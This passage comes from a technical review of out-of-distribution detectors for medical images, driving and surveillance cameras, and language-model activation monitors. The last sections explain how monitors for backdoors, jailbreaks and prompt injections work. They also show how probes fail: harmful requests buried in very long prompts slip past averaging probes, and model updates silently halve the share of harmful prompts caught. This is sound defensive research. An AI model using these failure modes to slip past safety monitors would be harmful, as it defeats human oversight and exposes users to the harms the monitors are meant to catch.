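| MSP | 46.7% | 48.9% | 71.6% | 49.0% |
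| ViM | 45.8% | 47.0% | 59.3% | 58.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.9% | 80.1% | 90.6% | 57.4% |
| Autoencoder | 86.5% | 77.8% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 92.6% | 83.8% | 93.1% | 57.2% |
| MaRS | 93.4% | 83.4% | 94.0% | 59.2% |

MSP could not detect a new scanner, while three detectors that store training-set statistics scored above 90%. ViM also stores these statistics but did as badly as MSP. A detector that used only the residual outside the principal subspace scored 92.1% on the new scanners, so the logits that ViM adds to its residual probably caused its poor result.

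The results on skin images limit how much a clinic could rely on any of these detectors. No method exceeded 59.2% on the new lesion type, though this may be partly because the training set had only 1,535 images. A monitor could therefore work well as a check on equipment and still miss a disease that was absent from its training data.

Di Salvo and colleagues attribute the advantage of MaRS over the plain autoencoder to the uneven spread of the errors. On the tissue slides, fewer than a third of the principal directions held over 90% of the variance. The autoencoder rebuilds even ordinary images imperfectly in those directions, so a large error there is weak evidence that an image is abnormal. In the other directions its errors are small and stable, so even a slight increase is unusual. Dividing by the variance magnifies such increases, as it did for the foggy fox, but here the resulting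 alarm is correct.

To check the explanation, they computed the ratio of squared errors on breast-cell images to those on ordinary slides. This ratio was 1.64 times as high in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. However, the breast-cell images belong to a group so unlike the training slides that the plain autoencoder already detected it with an AUROC of 99.9%. The measurement would be stronger evidence about scanners if they had repeated it on the slides from new scanners.

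MaRS's gain over the normalised Mahalanobis distance is also small. Average AUROC, including the easy group, was 86.0% for MaRS and 85.3% for Mahalanobis. MaRS has a practical advantage with larger backbones, because its performance held steady as the number of features doubled from 384 to 768, while the Mahalanobis distance generally got worse.

### Artefacts the detector discounts

Dividing by variance also reduces how much changes along high-variance directions add to the score. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that this hides some artefacts. They found that detectors are usually better at catching an artefact when it resembles the part of the image that the classifier examines. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed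 to see someone in a black gorilla suit.

Their main tests used a classifier that labels skin lesions as malignant or benign, trained on 25,266 photographs without ink marks, rulers or the colour charts that doctors place beside a lesion. The detectors then had to flag photographs with ink or a chart. The researchers left out charts that covered 10% or more of the picture, because detectors caught those easily whatever their colour.

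They sorted artefacts by how far their average colour was from the lesions' average, a reddish brown. Red ink and red, orange or yellow charts counted as similar. Green, purple or black ink and green, blue, black or grey charts counted as dissimilar. They tested 40 detectors with 3,795 settings and averaged the results over 25 trained networks. The table gives AUROC for four of the detectors on a ResNet-18.

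| Detector | Red ink | Dissimilar ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| ViM | 75.3% | 74.5% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| MSP | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |

Averaged over ink and charts, detectors that use hidden layers lost 7.1 points when the colour was dissimilar, while those that use the outputs or the last features lost 1.5 points. Anthony and colleagues put ViM in the second group although it stores training statistics, so storing them does not by itself explain the larger loss.

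For charts, the bias hardly matters in practice, because the Mahalanobis distance was 40 points better than MSP even on the dissimilar colours. For ink, the bias could change which detector an engineer chooses, because Mahalanobis was better than MSP on red ink but worse on the other colours. Detecting those other colours matters too, since classification accuracy was 20 points lower on pictures with purple ink and 9 points lower with black.

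Pictures with red charts might differ from pictures with blue ones in other ways, so the researchers recoloured the charts digitally. The Mahalanobis distance scored 93.8% on similar charts recoloured black and 96.1% on dissimilar charts recoloured to match the lesion.

A chest X-ray experiment gives better evidence that the training task matters. The classifier was trained to detect enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the artefact was a square covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 6.3% lower for the darkest square than for the brightest. The researchers then darkened the hearts in all the images and trained new classifiers. This time, AUROC was 4.3% lower for bright squares than for dark ones. The squares had not changed, so the reversal must come from what the networks had learned.

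### Why dissimilar colours escape

If skin photographs vary a lot in colour, their features will have a large variance along some principal directions. An ink mark that moves the features by 2 along a direction with a variance of 4 adds only 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, about as much as an ordinary photograph contributes along that direction.

To test this, Anthony and colleagues measured how well each principal direction separates similar from dissimilar artefacts. If $\mathrm{AUC}_k$ is the AUROC for this task along direction $k$, the sensitivity is

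$$I_k=\max(\mathrm{AUC}_k,\;1-\mathrm{AUC}_k)$$

In an early layer of the network, directions with more variance tended to be more sensitive to colour (rank correlation 0.47). The researchers then removed the five most colour-sensitive directions, the columns of $U$, from the features before computing the score:

$$z_\perp=(I-UU^\top)\,z$$

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* used pictures of colour charts to choose which directions to remove, then tested the result on ink. Its supplement reports that removing five directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on dissimilar ink from 63.6% to 75.8%, while red ink stayed at about 77%. Removing ten lowered the figures to 59.4% and 53.7%, and one other detector got worse even with five removed. An operator would also need labelled pictures of artefacts to choose the directions.

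The 12-point gain from deleting the colour directions suggests that the proposed cause is incomplete. If those directions had merely counted for too little, deleting them should have changed little. The gain is easier to explain if the directions lowered the scores of pictures with dissimilar ink, because those pictures lay closer to the stored means along them than ordinary pictures did.

The size of the effect is also open to doubt. Only 22 photographs had red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black, and averaging over 25 networks does not make up for so few photographs. For each kind of artefact, the researchers reported the layer that detected it best, which an operator could not know in advance. At some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

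A test on metal nuts provides even weaker evidence. The nearest-neighbour detector scored 71.0% on one ink colour and 36.9% on another, but there were only eight pictures of each. The two inks were also almost equally far from the colour of the nuts, at distances of 40.9 and 45.1, with the cut-off between them at 42.

Training on randomly recoloured photographs did not remove the bias, but mild recolouring improved the Mahalanobis detector to 85.6% on red ink and 70.9% on the other colours, and the classifier lost almost no accuracy.

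### General benchmarks with corruption as the target

On everyday photographs, detectors built on training-set statistics do not consistently outperform other detectors. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) introduced BROAD, a benchmark with five types of shift, and found existing detectors unreliable across them. Methods often failed completely on some types, which the paper attributes to researchers usually testing on only a few types.

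In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the detectors from OpenOOD on eight collections of altered images, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The collections included ImageNet-C, artistic pictures, computer-generated images and adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly to fool the classifier. The researchers took the detectors' settings from tests with new classes and did not tune them to the alterations.

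The paper's own method, PLF (piecewise linear function), came second on average, close behind the leader. Most of its competitors did well on only some of the alterations. Like ReAct, PLF reshapes each feature before computing the energy, but it uses three straight segments instead of a single cap. The segments meet at quantiles of the feature values on known images. PLF has to store these quantiles, but they take up far less space than a covariance matrix.

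Detectors that use training statistics did not perform best on CIFAR-10-C. In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) measured how well ten detectors separated corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones, and also tested adversarial images. The table gives AUROC for six of the detectors.

| Detector | CIFAR-10-C | Adversarial CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 62.6% | 35.5% |
| TASTE | 61.9% | 61.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.5% | 46.5% |
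| MSP | 61.2% | 35.8% |
| ViM | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 58.2% |

The detectors differ little on corrupted images, and none would be much use as an alarm for image quality. On adversarial images, the three detectors that store features or their statistics did clearly better than MSP and energy. Adversarial attacks often leave the classifier confident in a wrong label, so its outputs give little warning.

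Differences between the backbones may partly explain the contrast with the slide scanners. The CIFAR-10 network was trained to classify the same kind of images, which tends to make its features less sensitive to differences in quality. The transformer used for the slides was not trained to classify tissue, so its features may have kept more information about the scanner. Slides from one laboratory also probably look more alike than photographs of animals and vehicles do, which would make a change easier to detect.

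TASTE, the detector that Kozyra and Reinert propose, aims to flag only changes that affect the classifier. It combines the classifier's probability for its chosen class, $f(x)$, with an estimate of the density of training images, $p(x)$:

$$T(x)=\Delta f(x)+\nabla\log p(x)^\top\nabla f(x)$$

Here $\nabla$ is the gradient, which measures how a quantity changes as the pixels change, and $\Delta f$ measures the curvature of $f$. On images from the training distribution, $T$ averages zero. A shift of any size in a direction that does not affect $f$ leaves that average unchanged. Kozyra and Reinert tested this on handwritten digits, with a classifier that tolerates moving a digit around the frame but not rotating it. Rotating the digits raised the score as accuracy fell, while moving them changed neither.

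## Road and surveillance cameras

Published tests of detectors on driving images have produced very different results. A benchmark presented in April 2026 compared nine detectors from four families on simulated and real driving images. Besides distance-based detectors, it included density-based ones, which estimate how common an image's features were in training, and reconstruction-based ones, which score an image by the error in rebuilding it. The fourth family uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones. The distance-based detectors performed best and most consistently, with the density-based ones close behind.

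In *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems*, Huber (2024) tested leading detectors against ageing image sensors, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur, and found weaknesses in every detector. Even altering single pixels, as a failing sensor does, could noticeably change a detector's performance.

### Weather as a target or a disturbance

The April benchmark made its unfamiliar images by applying three weather effects and four adversarial attacks to driving pictures, so a detector scored higher if it flagged fog. Huber was testing robustness, which suggests that he treated corruption as a disturbance. A detector that finds unknown objects on a clear day should still find them when one pixel has failed. High sensitivity to appearance therefore hurts a detector in robustness tests like Huber's, although it helps in tests like the April benchmark.

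The two results are compatible for other reasons too. The benchmark ranked the families against each other, and the best of nine detectors can still have serious weaknesses. The benchmark also did not test dirty lenses, motion blur or worn sensors.

Huber called the single-pixel result unexpected, but a Mahalanobis detector could behave this way if a stuck pixel shifted the features slightly along a direction in which training images hardly vary. This sensitivity would raise a detector's score on the April benchmark, because the detector is supposed to flag adversarial attacks, which usually change an image only slightly.

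### A density model for both kinds of shift

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) aim for a single monitor that flags both new objects and new conditions. They use the training set of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, as the reference. A separate, general-purpose pretrained network extracts the features, so the monitor needs no access to the car's own vision system.

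They tried five ways of describing the training features. The most successful was a normalising flow, a reversible network $g$ that learns to reshape the cloud of training features into a standard Gaussian. The density of a new image's features $z$ is then

$$\log p(z)=\log\mathcal N\bigl(g(z);0,I\bigr)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right|$$

The first term measures how close the reshaped features are to the centre of the Gaussian. The second term corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $z$. A low density marks the image as unfamiliar. If $g$ could only shift, rotate and rescale the features, the score would rank images exactly as the Mahalanobis distance from a single mean does. A flow can also fit curved or lopsided feature distributions.

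Each layer of the flow splits its input into two parts, $a$ and $b$. It leaves $a$ alone and changes $b$ to

$$b'=b\odot e^{s(a)}+t(a)$$

where $s$ and $t$ are small networks and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Because $a$ is still available afterwards, the step is easy to undo, and its contribution to the second term of the density is just the sum of the entries of $s(a)$.

The table gives FPR95, the share of out-of-distribution images a detector misses when it accepts 95% of ordinary Cityscapes images. The methods in all three columns use a flow. Grounding DINO is a network that finds objects from written descriptions.

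| Images to flag | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 34% | 46% |
| Artificial objects added to Cityscapes | 2% | 49% | 69% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 48% | 83% |
| Thick synthetic fog | 0% | 10% | 54% |
| Synthetic rain | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% | 7% | 46% |
| Real rain | 35% | 25% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 5% | 28% |
| Night | 2% | 16% | 31% |

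Grounding DINO flagged all the images with synthetic rain but missed about a third of those with real rain. Keser and colleagues point out that the synthetic rain imitates water on the lens, while the real images show rain in the scene. The April benchmark also used synthetic weather, so its results may not carry over to real storms. Missing light fog is less worrying if the car's vision system still works in it.

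DINOv2 was the worst of the three at detecting weather. Its features change little when an image is blurred, which helps a classifier but makes them poorly suited to detecting fog. It was also the worst at detecting new objects, so its low sensitivity to weather did not help with that task.

Whole-image scores also make it unclear what the monitor detected. The pictures of real obstacles come from a different collection, so the monitor may have detected unfamiliar streets rather than the obstacles. The artificial objects avoid this problem because a generative model added them to Cityscapes pictures, but the monitor may have detected traces of the editing.

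For comparison, Keser and colleagues ran seven existing detectors on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel. The table shows AUROC for three of these detectors and for two flows. GradNorm scores an image by the size of the gradients it produces in the network.

| Detector | Real obstacles | Artificial objects | Thick synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
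| Energy | 50% | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Nearest neighbours | 68% | 49% | 57% | 42% |
| GradNorm | 80% | 45% | 98% | 99% |
| Flow, ImageNet features | 86% | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Flow, Grounding DINO features | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The nearest-neighbour detector did poorly even though fog and rain were among the conditions it was meant to detect, as they were in the April benchmark. Comparing distances can detect bad weather only if the weather changes the features, and results vary with the backbone here as they did for ImageNet classifiers. Part of the weakness may come from adapting these detectors to segmentation, because a segmentation network produces logits for every pixel, which have to be combined into one score for the whole image.

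Ordinary ImageNet features were enough for most of the improvement on fog. With a flow and a ResNet-50, they reached 93% on thick fog, compared with 86% for features from a foundation model (a network pretrained on very large and varied data). The broader pretraining helped more with new objects.

The flow needs no examples of unfamiliar images, but Keser and colleagues use a few, along with familiar ones, to set the alarm threshold. A threshold set using images of snow could work poorly for rain.

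### What a driving monitor can do with the score

Keser and colleagues tested whether low-density images cause mistakes by running Cityscapes-trained segmentation networks on street scenes from India. They measured mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by their combined area, then averages over classes. A ResNet-50 network scored 43.6% on all the images, 46.9% on the half most like Cityscapes and 49.4% on the closest quarter. The density score does identify harder images, but a car cannot ignore three-quarters of what it sees, so it would need some cautious way of driving through those scenes.

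Rejecting individual pixels discards less of an image than rejecting the whole image. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) used the Mahalanobis distance to reject pixels labeled by networks trained on Cityscapes. Across four driving datasets, including ones the networks had not seen, this made the remaining pixels less likely to be mislabeled but left a smaller share of each image labeled.

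A single density score still cannot distinguish fog from an obstacle, and the car may need to respond differently to each. Foggy Lost and Found, introduced in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), is useful for testing this because it has pictures with both. It is a foggy version of the real-obstacle pictures that Keser and colleagues used. If a monitor scores a foggy road with an obstacle no higher than the same foggy road without one, it has detected only the fog.

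### Moving a surveillance detector to another camera

A fixed surveillance camera makes the stored reference much narrower, because nearly every training frame shows the same background. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tests a detector built for one such collection of footage on another. The detector has to flag frames with unusual events, such as a bicycle on a footpath or a person throwing something.

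Rashidi used four pretrained networks without further training and stored their features for ordinary frames. A new frame's score depends on its cosine similarity to the five closest stored frames, $z_{(1)},\dots,z_{(5)}$:

$$A(z)=1-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\cos\bigl(z,z_{(j)}\bigr)$$

On three datasets, the nearest-neighbour detector averaged an AUROC of 70.7% when its reference data came from the same dataset as the test frames, and 50.5% when it came from another. With the same switch, a Mahalanobis detector, which uses one mean and one covariance for all ordinary frames, fell from 70.4% to 49.7%.

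These averages combine quite different results. The next table adds a fourth dataset, ShanghaiTech, and gives the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC with DINOv2 features for each dataset. Ped1 and Ped2 show pedestrian walkways, and the other two show university campuses.

| Source of the reference | Tested on Ped1 | Tested on Ped2 | Tested on Avenue | Tested on ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
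| Ped1 | 68.8% | 56.4% | 43.6% | 38.0% |
| Ped2 | 48.4% | 90.1% | 39.1% | 35.0% |
| Avenue | 46.2% | 57.0% | 62.5% | 49.8% |
| ShanghaiTech | 54.0% | 71.4% | 48.6% | 68.6% |

When the detector used training-set statistics from ShanghaiTech, which covers several scenes, it still gave a useful score on Ped2. When it used statistics from Ped2, it usually ranked ordinary ShanghaiTech frames as more unusual than anomalous ones. An operator could not have predicted either result from the scores the detector got when it was tested on the same dataset that supplied its statistics.

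Rashidi also argues that stronger features transfer worse, because DINOv2 had the best same-dataset average and the largest drop on new datasets. This is weak evidence, since all four networks averaged between 49.0% and 51.1% on new datasets. DINOv2 dropped more mostly because it started higher.

Even without a change of camera, the detector would overwhelm an operator. At ten frames a second, with a threshold that catches 90% of anomalous frames, it would produce a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour on the same dataset and 32,456 on a new one, compared with 32,400 for a random score. These figures count every frame separately. A real system could merge a run of flagged frames into one alarm, but the detector still flagged about 73% of ordinary frames on the same dataset.

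### Features or reference

Rashidi attributes the drop to the features. The nearest-neighbour score uses only the closest stored frames, while the Mahalanobis score fits one Gaussian to all of them, yet both fell by about 20 points. Rashidi reasons that since such different formulas failed alike, the cause must be the features they share, which describe the appearance of one scene.

But the two detectors also share the stored reference, and Rashidi's results suggest that it matters a great deal. All four figures in the Ped2 column come from the same test frames and DINOv2 features, and only the reference changes, yet AUROC ranges from 56.4% to 90.1%. The features therefore contained enough information to find most of the anomalies on Ped2, but a reference from elsewhere made much of it unusable.

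AUROC compares frames from the new camera with each other, so an unfamiliar background that raised every score equally would not explain the loss. AUROC drops when the frames are so far from the reference that an anomaly hardly changes their distance from it.

Suppose the features of ordinary frames from a new camera lie 10 units from the stored reference. A passing cloud moves the features 0.5 units directly away from the reference, and a bicycle moves them 1 unit at right angles to that direction. The cloudy frame is then 10.5 units from the reference and the bicycle frame $\sqrt{10^2+1^2}\approx10.05$, so the detector ranks the cloud as more unusual. Measured from the new camera's own average, the distances are 0.5 for the cloud and 1 for the bicycle, which correctly ranks the bicycle as more unusual.

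To separate the causes, one could keep the features and rebuild the reference from a short stretch of the new camera's footage, which Rashidi proposes as future work. If AUROC returned to the same-dataset level, the old reference would be the main problem. The same-dataset results already show that a full training set is enough, but how little footage would suffice is still unknown. Someone would first have to check the footage for anomalies.

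A researcher could also test the features without a stored reference, by training a linear classifier to recognise anomalies in labelled frames from three of the datasets and trying it on the fourth. If the classifier worked there, the features would contain signs of an anomaly that hold across scenes, which comparison with a distant reference had failed to use. If it failed while a new reference worked, the features would describe anomalies only relative to each scene, and every new camera would need its own reference.

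## Monitors that read a language model's activations

A language model processes a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token at every layer. These numbers, called activations, correspond to the features of an image classifier. The model already computes them to generate its answer, so a monitor can read them with little extra computation.

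One kind of monitor is an anomaly score, which compares activations with means and spreads stored from ordinary prompts, much as the Mahalanobis distance does for images. It needs no examples of what it should catch. The other kind is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. Engineers then freeze the probe's weights and alarm threshold. Both kinds can go out of date when users start sending different prompts, or when a company replaces the language model, because the new model produces different activations even for the same prompt.

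### Distance from ordinary prompts, layer by layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built an anomaly score from the way activations change between layers. Let $h_\ell$ be the activations of the prompt's last token at layer $\ell$, before the model has written anything. The monitor takes the difference between neighbouring layers and measures how unusual it is:

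$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell,\qquad s_\ell=\sqrt{\sum_j\left(\frac{\delta_{\ell,j}-\mu_{\ell,j}}{\sigma_{\ell,j}}\right)^2}$$

The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from 200 clean prompts. This is a Mahalanobis distance without the covariances, which 200 prompts could not reliably estimate for activations with thousands of dimensions. A second step puts the scores of all layers on a common scale, collects them in a vector $z$ and computes a distance that does allow for correlations between layers:

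$$D=\sqrt{(z-\bar z)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\bar z)}$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is a covariance estimate stabilised for small samples. An unusually small or unusually large change at some layer raises $D$. The second step could therefore flag inputs that produce very weak activations, which the plain Mahalanobis detector tends to classify as in-distribution.

Min and colleagues tested the monitor on backdoors (hidden triggers a compromised model has learned to obey), jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text the model is asked to process). The jailbreaks in the table tell the model to act as an AI without rules, and the injections contain malicious code.

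| Model | Backdoor triggers missed | Jailbreaks caught | Code caught in emails | Code caught in programming questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 92% | 100% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the misses on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-14B came from one backdoored version of each model. The monitor caught every injection whose instructions were in plain text.

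Reading all the layers helped because the signal did not always appear in the same layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, Min and colleagues' monitor missed 0.9% of backdoor triggers when it read every layer and 14.2% when it read only the third layer from the end.

The last two columns suggest that the score responds to how far a prompt departs from the calibration prompts, whatever the cause. Malicious code stands out in an email but much less in a programming question. If the score does respond to any departure, an employee who pastes harmless code into an email might also set off the alarm.

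The calibration prompts must therefore match how people use the model. Calibrating on a general set of instructions did not work for emails or programming questions, so the researchers used clean prompts of the same type. An assistant that handled only emails at first would need new calibration prompts once users began asking it about code.

Even with matching prompts, the monitor raised more false alarms than the 10% Min and colleagues aimed for. The rate averaged between 12% and 16%, depending on the model, in the backdoor tests and reached 22% in one of the jailbreak tests. The monitor blocks whatever it flags, so at a 15% false-alarm rate it would refuse 150 of every 1,000 ordinary requests.

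The researchers attribute the excess to the small calibration set. But chance should push the rate below 10% about as often as above it, and the rate was below 10% in only 2 of the 56 backdoor tests. The way they set the threshold may be a cause. They leave each calibration prompt out when refitting $\hat\Sigma$ but do not describe leaving it out of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. If they left it in, the calibration prompts would look slightly more typical than new ones.

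Training on labelled examples greatly improves detection of some threats. The monitor's AUROC with Llama-3 was 64.7% on harmful requests without any jailbreak wording. LLMScan, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the same requests, reached 98.6%, although it needs dozens of extra passes through the model for each prompt. Measuring distance from ordinary prompts was a poor way to extract the information in the model's internal responses.

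### Probes on long prompts and conversations

Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report which changes in the prompts made them fail. The simplest probe multiplies the activations $x_j$ of each token by learned weights $w$ and averages over the $n$ tokens:

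$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^\top x_j$$

This probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks placed in very long prompts. The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding a short request with large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 0.2, so the probe flags it, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request.

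An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 87.9% of long attacks. What worked was to average over short windows and keep the highest result. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected uses windows of $w=10$ tokens, with a learned weight $\alpha_j$ and score $v_j$ for each token:

$$f=\max_t\frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

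In the example, a window inside the harmful request averages 5 however long the prompt is. But a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens contains almost 900,000 windows, and a single window with a high average causes a false alarm. One probe that used the maximum over single tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. The table compares the selected probe with four alternatives.

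| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Highest window average (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
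| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The window-based probe, trained only on short prompts and conversations, worked about as well as probes trained on long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much because their activations do not fit in the processors' memory.

Conversations in which harmful intent emerges over several turns remained difficult to classify, even though the training data included some. The probes that missed few of these attacks also flagged most harmless conversations about security. The figures in the last column are all multiples of 1/61, so they probably come from 61 conversations, and small differences between them mean little.

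Asking another language model to judge every prompt costs over 10,000 times as much as running a probe. Kramár and colleagues therefore relied on the probe in clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. Because Gemini receives only uncertain cases, it cannot correct the averaging probe's errors on long attacks, which that probe confidently scores as harmless.

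### Replacing the model under a frozen probe

A frozen probe can also fail when the prompts stay the same but the language model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the language model with a later version and kept the probe and threshold. They studied 16 updates of public models, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases.

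The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.6 points. The table shows six of the cases. "Base" means a model not yet trained to follow instructions, and the second column gives the new false-alarm rate divided by the old one.

| Update | False alarms, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
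|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 91.7%, 91.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 92.0%, 92.1% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 91.6%, 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 90.9%, 91.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83.1%, 83.5% | 98.6%, 98.6% |
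| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 97.8%, 97.3% |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is slightly higher because it averages ratios over many random splits of the data. The same update caused an especially large increase in false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At one middle layer, the probe flagged 48.0% of these prompts, up from 5.3%.

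The last row shows a more dangerous failure. The probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before and raised almost no false alarms, so an operator watching for complaints would not notice the problem.

Neither failure showed up in AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An update that adds the same amount to every score, or multiplies every score by the same positive factor, keeps that order but can move prompts across the fixed threshold. Suppose harmless prompts have Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the update moves the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.3, the same threshold flags about 15%.

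Shire and Kim tested whether these two numbers are enough to explain the effect of real updates. They shifted and stretched the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counted how many crossed the threshold. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer with preregistered predictions, and in 77.3% of the 22 where the false-alarm rate had changed substantially.

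Four updates to models that already followed instructions did little harm, changing the false-alarm rate by at most 22%. Updates from base models did more damage, but the type of update may not be the only reason, because those updates also differed in how Shire and Kim formatted the prompts.

A controlled experiment on one Mistral model suggests that the content of the new training also matters. Further training on safety data changed the false-alarm rate more than five times as much as training on general instructions, though the experiment included only one run of each. The researchers think safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful.

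### Resetting the threshold

The simplest fix is to run 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This requires no new labels. In the nine cases of the study's first phase, mostly updates from base to instruction-tuned models, it brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Detection did not always recover after the reset. For the Mistral base model, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update, and on a second dataset it caught 62.6%, down from 71.3%. In the other seven cases, detection stayed close to its old level or rose. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hold steady while the order changes among the highest-scoring harmless prompts, which determine a 1% threshold.

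An operator can use the same stored prompts to check whether a reset is necessary. Shire and Kim estimated the change in the false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and raised a warning if the rate appeared to have doubled or halved. Over 156 combinations of update and layer, this caught 91.8% of the harmful changes and cleared 89.8% of the harmless ones. A check based on AUROC caught 1.9% of the harmful changes. A general test for any difference between the old and new scores caught 96.6% of them but cleared only 54.3% of the harmless changes.

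More ambitious repairs were less reliable. One updates the mean and standard deviation that the probe uses to scale each activation, much like updating batch-normalisation averages. False alarms were 1.0 to 1.7 times the target when half the prompts were harmful, but 5 to 24 times the target with realistic traffic, in which 1% were harmful.

The cause is similar to the one in the earlier example of a batch containing only foxes. The probe learned its scaling from a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts, but almost all the traffic is harmless. Subtracting the traffic's average therefore moves harmless prompts to where the midpoint between harmful and harmless used to be, and more of them cross the threshold.

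Another repair was to learn a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This preserved AUROC, which the update had hardly changed, but one version left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. Shire and Kim recommend measuring the rate after every update and resetting the threshold if the rate has changed. This requires stored prompts that resemble the ones users send, as the anomaly score does.

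### Probes against the model's own confidence

Probes can also try to predict whether a language model's answer is wrong, where the obvious competitor is the model's own confidence. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models a list pairing names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and asked which task belonged to one of the names. A probe read the task from the activations. Their score compares the probe's choice with the model's answer:

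$$c=\begin{cases}+q & \text{if the probe and the model agree}\\ -q & \text{if they disagree}\end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the probe's confidence, and a low $c$ suggests that the model is wrong. The researchers froze the probes of six models and then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distraction. Under these changes, the score's AUROC was on average 10 points higher than that of the model's own confidence, compared with 12 points higher without any change. The score had the higher AUROC for every model under each change.

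When two changes occurred together, the average advantage fell to about 7 points, and on OLMoE the probe did worse than the model's own confidence. These figures measure only ranking, and as the Mistral updates show, a probe can keep its AUROC and still need a new threshold.

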